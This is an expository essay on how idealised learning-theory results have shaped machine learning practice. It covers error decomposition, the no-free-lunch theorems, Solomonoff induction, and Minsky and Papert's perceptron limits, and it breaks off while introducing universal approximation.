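# How well idealised theorems about learning have guided machine learning practice

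## What theorems about learning assume, and how to judge their influence

Machine learning means building computer programs by fitting them to examples rather than by writing rules. Learning theory is the mathematics of that practice. Its theorems establish how many examples a program needs, which patterns it can represent, and whether training will settle on a good answer. Each theorem holds under exact conditions, which real systems often don't meet.

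*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) dates the first questions of learning theory to the middle of the last century, when researchers asked what functions simple models of neurons could represent. The main question later became a statistical one, about when a pattern found in a finite sample holds for new cases. For simple systems, the answers covered every step from data to accuracy. But deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, works better than the classical theorems can guarantee or explain. Some plans for making AI safe call for formal guarantees, so it matters whether and how earlier theorems helped engineers.

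### The learning set-up

A spam filter receives an email and returns a label. Theorists suppose that emails and their correct labels come from a data distribution, a fixed but unknown set of probabilities over all possible pairs of email and label. A sample of *n* pairs forms the training set. A loss function scores each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The filter's training error is its average loss on the training set, and its true error is its average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute the true error, so engineers estimate it with the test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its training error.

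A learning algorithm chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of functions available to it, which never includes every conceivable filter. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) sets out a framework for philosophers in which the distribution may have any shape, but this generality requires the analysis to be relative to a hypothesis class. A typical theorem therefore guarantees a result close to the best function in the class, which may still be a bad filter if the class contains only bad ones.

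The most important condition is the i.i.d. assumption, which says that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution. *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) lists five standard conditions: examples are independent and come from the same source, the distribution may take any form, labels may be noisy, the distribution does not change over time, and the learner does not know the distribution. Three of these let the theory cover more real problems. Independent sampling and a fixed distribution restrict it, and the paper identifies these two as hard to meet when data arrive over time.

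*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives two cases where the usual assumptions about training data fail. In drug discovery, people select by hand the compounds that receive labels, so the sample does not represent compounds in general. In time-series prediction, training examples often come from overlapping windows of one sequence and so share much of their content. The assumptions also fail for spam, since spammers change their wording once filters catch it. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), a work of pure theory, says the usual assumptions persist because they tend to be "assumptions of convenience", which simplify the analysis.

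A neural network is one kind of hypothesis class. It passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and puts each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Each setting of the weights gives one function in the class. The usual way to choose a setting is gradient descent, which starts from random weights, computes the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. In symbols, *θ* becomes *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the training loss and *η* for the step size, or learning rate. Because a count of mistakes changes in jumps, engineers minimise a smooth substitute for it. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, every local minimum is global and suitable downhill steps approach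 the lowest value. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

### Three sources of error

A disappointing filter may have too poor a hypothesis class, too little data or unfinished training. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate these causes by comparing four functions. Let *R* stand for true error. The best function of any kind is *f*\*, the best function in the class is *g*, the function in the class with the lowest training error is *h*, and the function that training returns is *k*. Then

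*R*(*k*) − *R*(*f*\*) = [*R*(*g*) − *R*(*f*\*)] + [*R*(*h*) − *R*(*g*)] + [*R*(*k*) − *R*(*h*)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when no function in the class fits well enough. The second is the estimation error, which arises when the function that best fits a finite sample is not the best in the class. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when training stops before reaching the lowest training error. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any learner on any data. Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over the random choice of training set.

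Suppose that some emails are ambiguous, so that even the best possible filter misclassifies 2 per cent. The best filter in the class misclassifies 5 per cent. The filter with the lowest training error on a sample of 1,000 emails has a true error of 9 per cent, and the filter that training returns has a true error of 10 per cent. The excess of 8 points splits into 3 for approximation, 4 for estimation and 1 for optimisation. Minimising the training error would remove only the 1 point of optimisation error; reducing the other seven would require a different class or more data. An engineer sees only a training error of, say, 4 per cent and a test error near 10, hence a generalisation gap of about 6 points, and has to guess how the excess error splits.

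Bottou and Bousquet also set out how the quantities typically move when an engineer changes one choice:

| | Larger hypothesis class | More examples | Looser stopping tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | unchanged |
| Optimisation error | varies | varies | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

The first column holds the best-known advice in classical learning theory, which is not to make the class too large. The support for this advice is weaker than it looks. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that writers usually present the trade-off between approximation and estimation as a universal fact that follows from the decomposition, although it does not follow. Theorists can prove only an upper limit on the estimation error, and that limit grows with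 the class. For functions that depend linearly on *d* adjustable numbers, Bottou and Bousquet quote a limit proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. If the unknown constant is set to 1 for illustration, the limit for 100 adjustable numbers and 10,000 examples is 10 percentage points, which is informative. With a million adjustable numbers and the same number of examples, it is 1,000 percentage points. This is a vacuous bound, meaning that it is true but leaves open whether the actual error is large or small.

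*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise notes that, for some networks now in use, the trade-off suggests that learning should be impossible but does not prove it. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat mistakenly cited a version of the trade-off as a fundamental limit on neural networks, and concluded that designers would have to build the important properties in by hand. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* judges, with hindsight, that they were completely wrong.

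Most families of theorem concern one part of the split. Universal approximation theorems concern approximation error. PAC (probably approximately correct) learning and the theory of VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class is, concern estimation error. Convergence theorems for gradient descent concern optimisation error, and hardness theorems concern the computing time in the last row of the table. No-free-lunch theorems concern the whole sum, since they show that no single learning strategy can succeed on completely arbitrary data. Theorems that represent rational agents as utility maximisers fall outside the split because they concern the form of an agent's preferences, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

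Combining one theorem from each family into a complete guarantee is hard. The network that the approximation theorem supplies must satisfy the limits on weights or size that the estimation theorem assumes, and training must stay within those limits too. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to bound all three errors at once. Many analyses simply set the optimisation error to zero, as though training always found the lowest training error. The complete results it presents in detail are for a special architecture of parallel sub-networks, with a prescribed starting point and a step that pushes the weights back within bounds. Other researchers have since dropped that step in specific regression models. Attention-based networks, the kind behind current language models, remain future work. In *Deep learning theory vs traditional theory of algorithms*,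 Arora worries more fundamentally that notions such as a network's "capacity" have no independent meaning until one understands the path its weights take during training. If so, the total error can still be split into three parts, but bounding each part separately can't be expected to give a tight bound on the total.

### Kinds of theorem

An existence theorem proves that something exists without giving a method for finding it. The standard example is universal approximation, which proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some setting of the weights in a wide enough network approximates the function as closely as one likes. A guarantee proves that a particular algorithm, run under stated conditions, will keep the error below a stated level with a stated probability. An impossibility result rules out every procedure of some kind. An engineer who reads an existence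 theorem as a guarantee will expect training to find the weights that the theorem proves exist, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find them.

Theorems also differ in which instances they cover. A worst-case result is about the hardest instance in a class, while an average-case result is about typical instances under an assumed distribution of problems. A worst-case guarantee is strong because it holds for every instance in the class, though its bounds are often too loose to use. But a single contrived instance, which an engineer may never meet, is enough to prove that no algorithm always succeeds, so a worst-case impossibility result is weak.

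The simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems such as allocating supplies at least cost, is the classic example of why a worst-case theorem alone is a poor reason to reject an algorithm. It takes exponential time in the worst case but works well in practice. Average-case analysis did not convincingly explain this, because real problems look too little like random ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* combines the two approaches by measuring the expected running time when the worst input is changed slightly at random. By that measure the simplex method needs only polynomial time, so small random changes are enough to disrupt its bad cases. Engineers had already been using the method for decades when this result appeared.

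### Five questions about influence

A theorem can be correct and famous and still have had no effect on what anyone built. Five questions bring its influence into view:

1. What does the theorem assume?
2. What does it prove?
3. Which engineering decision did it change?
4. Did the decision turn out well?
5. Did it turn out well for the reason that the theorem gives?

Bottou and Bousquet's own analysis is a convenient test case. They compare ordinary gradient descent, which reads the whole training set before each step, with stochastic gradient descent, which reads one random example. They assume independent examples, bounded data, a convex loss and functions that depend linearly on their weights, and they prove upper limits on the time each method needs to reach a given excess error. Under the slowest estimation rate they allow, cutting excess error tenfold raises the limit about a hundredfold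 for gradient descent and tenfold for the stochastic method, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent is the worse optimiser, but it learns better when time is short because it does not spend time refining the fit to a sample that only approximates the underlying distribution.

Engineers did adopt stochastic methods for large datasets, and the choice turned out very well. On the third question, Bottou and Bousquet write that others had already described the effect and seen it in experiments, so their theorem explained a practice more than it started one. On the fifth, deep networks are neither linear in their weights nor convex, so the explanation may not carry over to them.

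The fifth question needs a controlled comparison, because a method's success is weak evidence of why it worked. A team might add a penalty on large weights because a generalisation bound grows with the size of the weights, and find that test error falls. The penalty may have shrunk the generalisation gap, as the theorem suggests, but it may also have changed the effective step size, or the team may have tuned the new system for longer than the old one. To tell these explanations apart, the team has to train both versions with the same data, computing time and tuning effort, vary only the penalty, and measure the gap as well as the final error. Then it should shrink the weights by some other means and check whether the benefit remains. Deep learning is well suited to such experiments because, as Simon and colleagues observe, a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss. But for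 many famous theorems nobody has made these comparisons, so the fifth question remains unanswered.

### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017 researchers argued publicly about how much of this understanding the field had. Accepting a Test of Time award at NIPS, the field's main conference, Ali Rahimi of Google said that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that practitioners had methods that worked but could not explain why.

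Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* he argued that inventions almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous. By his account, the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because their losses were non-convex and convergence was therefore not guaranteed. He compared the field's preference for convex methods with proofs to looking for lost car keys under a street light.

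If LeCun is right, the lack of a theorem changed a major decision for the worse. But he was involved in that history, and his letter leaves out rival explanations such as small datasets and slow computers.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was one of teaching, not theory: newcomers saw whole systems that worked like magic, and needed simple experiments and simple theorems to learn from. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), by Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, puts better experiments ahead of more mathematics in its account of rigour. The two still disagreed about whether a field that cannot yet explain why its methods work has a fault to correct or is merely young.

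The addendum also shows how easily people misread causes. One of the speech's examples of unstable training came from a software bug, so it was not evidence about the algorithm. A change in rounding had turned a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. In another example, gradient descent failed to settle when training a two-layer network. The problem was extremely lopsided, with a condition number (a measure of lopsidedness) of 10²⁰, and a colleague suspected that this was to blame. Rahimi and Recht reduced the number to 10⁵, saw similar behaviour, and kept the example. According to the news report *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed making such checks routine by removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and testing whether the rest still works.

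Three years later, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) held a panel called *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020). Lorenzo Rosasco, who works on both theory and algorithms, recalled that about fifteen years earlier engineers used the methods that theorists could analyse, and the mathematics was precise enough to inform design. He said several times that he was not sure the theory of deep learning was useful for deep learning. Rahimi's word "alchemy" was still in use in 2024, when Kolter's *Is this really science?* promised "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

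In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, but conceded that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They described the training of large models as still more alchemy than science. They also named exceptions, including rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones.

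## No-free-lunch theorems and the choice of learning algorithm

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm has the same error rate on cases it has not seen. This seems to make the choice of algorithm arbitrary. Researchers have often cited these "no-free-lunch" theorems as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem, but practice has since moved largely towards using one type of network for many kinds of data.

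### The proof by counting

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning's bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N), and the eater predicts which from the record of earlier mornings. Over three days, there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learning algorithm here is any rule that gives a prediction for every possible record. There are seven such records (the empty one, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN) and two possible predictions for each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

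Take any one of them and write down a pattern of hits and misses, say hit, miss, hit. Exactly one history produces it. The first prediction was right, so it fixes the first bowl. That bowl determines the second prediction, which was wrong, so the second bowl is the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. The third bowl follows in the same way. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns of hits and misses one to one, whatever the algorithm:

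| Share of wrong predictions | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of histories | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The average error is 1/2. The table is the same for a rule that predicts tomorrow's bowl will be like today's, a rule that predicts the opposite, and a rule that always predicts "tasty".

The argument also applies to classifiers such as the spam filter. Suppose there are *N* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and the training set shows the correct labels of *n* different inputs. Then *k*ᴺ⁻ⁿ functions agree with the training set. At any unseen input, *k*ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻¹ of them give each label, so whichever label the algorithm picks is right for one in *k* of the functions. With two labels, its error on unseen inputs, averaged over these functions, is therefore 1/2. The theorem counts only unseen inputs because an algorithm can get the others right by memorising them.

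Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with larger numbers. An unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0. But the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19 fits just as well and gives 9. The preference for the first formula cannot come from the data. It is an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

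A second version of the theorem, in a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, concerns the worst case instead of an average over problems. For every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is some task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though another learner solves that task perfectly. The other learner may simply be one that always returns the right function for that task. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for optimisation. Averaged over all functions, a search that heads downhill finds low points no faster than one that heads uphill.

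### What the average assumes

Giving the eight oatmeal histories equal weight is the same as letting a fair coin decide each bowl. After two tasty mornings, TTT and TTN are equally likely, so the record doesn't help predict the third. The averaged theorem thus amounts to saying that nobody can predict a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back to George Boole, who made it in 1854 about balls drawn from a bag. They also quote Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 described the assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

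As some defenders point out, the theorem also holds for certain unequal weightings, but only those that keep a particular symmetry, so the same complaint applies. Wolpert tried a more ambitious defence in 1996. He averaged over all possible weightings of problems and found that as many favour algorithm A over B as the reverse. But treating all weightings alike needs a justification too. He also put the burden of proof on an algorithm's users, who would have to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly answer that the claim of equivalence itself rests on an assumption, which Wolpert never justified.

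### Are all algorithms equivalent?

In one example, Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, the usual way to choose between algorithms. An engineer holds out part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-out part. Anti-cross-validation instead keeps the one that makes the most errors. The theorem implies that the two methods do equally well on average over all problems.

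Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average as a tool and says that the theorems are not an argument for it. He emphasises a more general formula, in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is applied to. He still uses the example of cross-validation, arguing that scientists' universal preference for it must correspond to some belief about which problems are likely, although nobody has managed to write that belief down.

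Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the theorem treats an algorithm as a function of data alone, while many standard algorithms also take a hypothesis class, which the user chooses. The class supplies the bias, and theorists can prove that some algorithms do well relative to that class. If an algorithm picks the function with the fewest training errors from a finite class of size |*F*|, its expected true error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln|*F*|/2*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the function with the most training errors comes, on average, within the same margin of the worst function in the class. A similar guarantee favours cross-validation over its opposite, which picks the candidate with the highest validation error. Both guarantees assume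 i.i.d. data.

Wolpert rejects guarantees of this kind as an answer because they hold the problem fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a user has one known training set and an unknown problem. The two sides disagree about what a justification should look like, but their mathematics is compatible. When the training set covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, cross-validation can beat anti-cross-validation by a wide margin on some problems, and it does not lose by much on any problem. The averages are still equal because almost all conceivable problems are noise. On those, every candidate has an error near 1/2, and tiny losses on a vast number of them cancel the large wins elsewhere. Wolpert speculates that this asymmetry might one day justify cross-validation.

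Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the reply does not justify the choice of hypothesis class. They also single out deep learning as a hard case, because its method is difficult to separate from its model.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches pessimistic conclusions without any averaging. His learners predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and a learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, a learner's predictions match the rest of the sequence, so the part up to that mistake determines the whole sequence. There are only countably many such beginnings, so each learner succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Each learner also has an "evil twin", which makes the opposite predictions and succeeds only where the first one fails. However, among learners that a computer can run, each has a rival that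 succeeds on all the same sequences and more. Some algorithms are therefore strictly better than others, contrary to Wolpert's slogan, although none is best.

Even granting all these objections, no learner works on every problem, so each needs an inductive bias. A related theorem shows that inferring human preferences from behaviour also requires one.

### Does each domain need its own learner?

The no-free-lunch theorems favour specialised algorithms no more than general ones, although many researchers concluded that, because no algorithm is best overall, engineers should build separate ones for images, text and tables. Even a learner designed for images has an average error of 1/2 over all conceivable problems. One bias could suit all the problems that people actually want to solve if those problems have enough in common, and only evidence about them can show whether they do.

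In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real-world learning problems share a bias towards simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings can't be shortened much, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compressing a file gives an upper limit on the file's complexity.

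To test whether real labels are compressible, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on labelled datasets and used the networks' predicted probabilities to encode the labels. A label that is given probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose 10,000 examples have two equally common labels, so that a plain list takes 10,000 bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels take only about 1,520 bits. The scheme then saves space if the compressed network and the decoding program together take fewer than the remaining 8,480 bits. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, the encoded labels, network and program together took up well under the length of a plain list, and the method also worked on two standard image collections. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much. Goldblum and colleagues used the same reasoning to prove a no-free-lunch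 theorem of their own. On random labels, a classifier can beat guessing only by about as many bits as its own description takes up, so its advantage per example vanishes as the dataset grows.

They then tested a bias meant for images on tabular data. They turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into small images with one pixel per feature, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks look for local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, which tables don't have. The networks still predicted well, and a compression-based bound accounted for most of their accuracy. The bias is therefore useful outside images, though learning something from a table is much easier than matching the best method for tables.

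Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas (for example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15) and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller ones did. Training on orderly text does not fully explain this preference, because untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than expected by chance, although training strengthened the tendency.

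Goldblum and colleagues' last argument concerns the engineer who picks a model by hand. Suppose a program instead tries 100 million models and keeps the one with the lowest error on 20,000 validation examples. They calculate that, with probability above 99 per cent, the chosen model's error on new data will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its validation error. (The formula they state gives a smaller figure, 2.4.) The gap is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Automatic selection therefore carries little risk of overfitting, though it can't help if none of the candidates is good.

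Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument based on Kolmogorov complexity. He wrote that a preference for short programs is one more assumption about which problems are likely, so it is fully consistent with the theorem. He is correct, but his answer does not defend the theorem's practical lesson against Goldblum and colleagues, who claim that the assumption fits real data across many domains. Their experiments support this claim.

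### Transformers and the case for specialists

The history of the field also supports Goldblum and colleagues. Engineers once used hand-designed features for images and separate statistical models for text. They replaced these with convolutional and recurrent networks, and then increasingly with attention-based networks called transformers. Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers also have limits. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out some short algorithms that need many steps. Letting a model write out intermediate steps loosens this limit.

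Some researchers still cite the theorem to defend specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use it to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task. They add that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this reasoning confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits people handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

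Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the sliver of tasks, but this matters little to an engineer, who also needs only a sliver. For narrower definitions, such as matching an educated adult, they object to the word "general" rather than appealing to the theorem. Their claim that a system gains by concentrating on fewer tasks is an argument about resources, and it could fail wherever tasks share enough structure for practice on one to help with another.

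*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised ones, offers more useful evidence. For tables, language models do best with only a handful of labelled examples, and decision-tree methods overtake them as the data grow. For graphs, one group of researchers changed only the wording that described the graph, keeping the graph, task and model the same, and accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In forecasting, another group removed the language model from three well-known systems. The simplified versions did better in most comparisons across thirteen datasets, and training and running time fell by up to a factor of a thousand. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated", for instance into separate encoders that process a graph before the language model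 receives it.

This counts against describing every problem in words, but much less against general learners. TabPFN, one of the strongest competitors in Rezaee's review, is a transformer trained on a huge variety of synthetic tables. It beats decision-tree methods on small datasets, and with light adaptation it also forecasts time series. Its bias comes mainly from its training data, and hardly at all from an architecture designed for tables. Engineers can thus share an architecture across domains but still need different training data or encoders for each, which they learned from experiments and could not have learned from the theorem.

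### Solomonoff induction

If simplicity is a good general bias, a learner could apply it to every possible program, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, each with a starting weight that halves for every extra bit of length. Programs lose weight as their predictions fail. Equivalently, the probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer running a random program prints output that begins with that sequence.

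Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee under log loss, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits when the predictor gave the actual outcome probability *p*. Its total loss exceeds that of any rival predictor with starting weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. A rival with a 1,000-bit program can therefore do better by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is.

Solomonoff induction is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because no computer can run it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot itself be computable.

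Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory can guide engineers. Program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a constant, but the difference for any particular sequence can be arbitrarily large. With a suitable choice of language, every practical method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so the advice to approximate it does not rule out any of them.

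Ebtekar and colleagues, writing in September 2026, ask a similar question of Goldblum and colleagues, namely what simplicity is relative to, and why. Pointing to the past success of simple models does not answer it, because the counting proof applies again if we treat each past problem as an input and its solution as the label. After any number of solved problems, every possible solution to the next one remains equally common. Neither experience nor evolution can therefore provide the first bias, though both can refine one.

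Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure program length from an "information vantage point", a universal computer with access to everything that the predictor's owner can look up. For example, someone with an internet connection can produce the long text of *Hamlet* with a short download command. They prove that a rival can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant. A rival that wins by 500 bits must have had about 500 bits of that information built in. They also prove that no short program can create such information. The theorem guarantees that no method within the owner's reach would have done much better, though the predictions may still be inaccurate. This guarantee requires no assumption that the world is simple.

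The proposal partly answers the objection about languages, since any better language the owner has is already among the things to look up. It is less useful to an engineer with a limited computer, because the guarantee covers only a predictor that nobody can run. Ebtekar and colleagues cite signs that real networks have a similar bias, including a proof that random weights in a wide network are disproportionately likely to give a function that a much narrower network could also compute. However, a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training.

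## What a network can represent: perceptron limits, universal approximation and depth

A learner's approximation error stays high if its hypothesis class contains no good function, however well its bias suits its problems. The first famous theorems about what networks can represent were negative results about the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron has a grid of light sensors, a set of detectors that each respond to some of the sensors, and an output unit. The output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

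### Parity and connectedness

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the task of answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron with one detector for each input, with weights *a* and *b*, answers yes when its weighted total exceeds a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. But then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so any perceptron that gets these cases right wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. Adding a third detector that responds only when both inputs are on solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the totals for zero, one and two active inputs are 0, 1 and 0.

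In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) built a general theory from such cases. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of sensors that any one detector depends on, so XOR needs order 2. Parity, which is whether an odd number of sensors is on, needs order *n* for *n* sensors. Because parity depends only on how many sensors are on, if some set of weights works, its average over all rearrangements of the sensors works too. After averaging, the total is a polynomial in the number *m* of active sensors, with degree at most the order. As *m* runs from 0 to *n*, the total must cross the threshold *n* times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least *n*. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 sensors and at most 40 connections to each detector, so no weights could have made it compute parity.

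A perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each of its detectors covers only a small patch of the grid. The proof uses four figures, each made of three long parallel bars. At each end, a link joins either the top and middle bars or the middle and bottom bars. The figure is connected if the two ends join different pairs, but one bar is loose if they join the same pair. When both ends join the top pair, the total must therefore not exceed the threshold. Switching either end alone to the bottom pair connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, switching both adds the two increases together, and the machine classifies the figure as connected even though the top bar is now loose. This is the XOR problem on a larger scale. For detectors that can cover points anywhere on the grid but only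 a limited number of them, Minsky and Papert report that a 100 by 100 grid (with opposite edges joined) needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points.

All these theorems limit which sensors each detector can use. Minsky and Papert remark that without some limit there is no theory, because one detector could compute the whole answer. Their limit excludes the networks that engineers use now. If each detector is a threshold unit connected to every sensor, 400 detectors can compute parity on 400 sensors. Detector *j* responds when at least *j* sensors are on, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. Minsky and Papert defined such machines as a separate family, "Gamba perceptrons". Today these machines would count as networks with one hidden layer, a layer between input and output.

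On machines with several trainable layers, *Perceptrons* offers only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". It describes confirming or rejecting this judgement as an important research problem.

### The book and the decline of neural networks

Marvin Minsky later said that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". The dates in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) do not fit this account well. Of the three main American groups, Bernard Widrow's had moved to adaptive filters and antennas in the mid-1960s, after failing to train networks with several adjustable layers. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its Minos machine in 1966 and turned to robots controlled by symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. Only Rosenblatt, who died in 1971,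 carried on. An official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, which favoured symbolic AI, could spend millions.

Minsky and Papert may still bear some of the blame despite the dates, because Minsky had argued publicly against perceptrons since the late 1950s, and researchers told Olazaran that those arguments had already had an effect. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" behind the work, and says that it was also driven by a belief that misleading attempts to apply neural networks were wasting money and effort. But Rosenblatt had published the perceptron's main weaknesses himself. In 1962 he listed the separation of a figure from its background, which is closely related to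 connectedness, among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. The lack of an effective way to train hidden layers probably mattered more than any theorem. Olazaran gives it less weight, partly because the thesis holds that evidence alone never settles scientific controversies.

After *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, many readers took it as proof that neural networks were a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which the reading helped to legitimise. Papert complains that the field "appropriated" the work, more than half of which concerned what perceptrons can do. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that the simple perceptron had only ever been "a temporary handhold". The book therefore came too late to start the decline of neural network research, though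 the common reading of it probably prolonged that decline. The decision to give up on deeper networks, which turned out badly, rested on the book's judgement that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", rather than on a theorem.

In the mid-1980s, researchers showed that backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every layer, could train hidden units. One small network learned XOR after 2,232 training presentations. Papert asked whether it was more impressive that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

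### Universal approximation

The success of these networks prompted mathematicians to ask what they could represent, so here practice came before theory. A network with one hidden layer of *n* units computes

*c*₁*σ*(*w*₁·*x* − *θ*₁) + … + *c*ₙ*σ*(*w*ₙ·*x* − *θ*ₙ),

where *x* is the list of inputs, *σ* is the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function in each unit) and the other symbols are adjustable numbers. By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous target and any tolerance, some *n* and some weights keep this output within the tolerance everywhere on a closed and bounded region.

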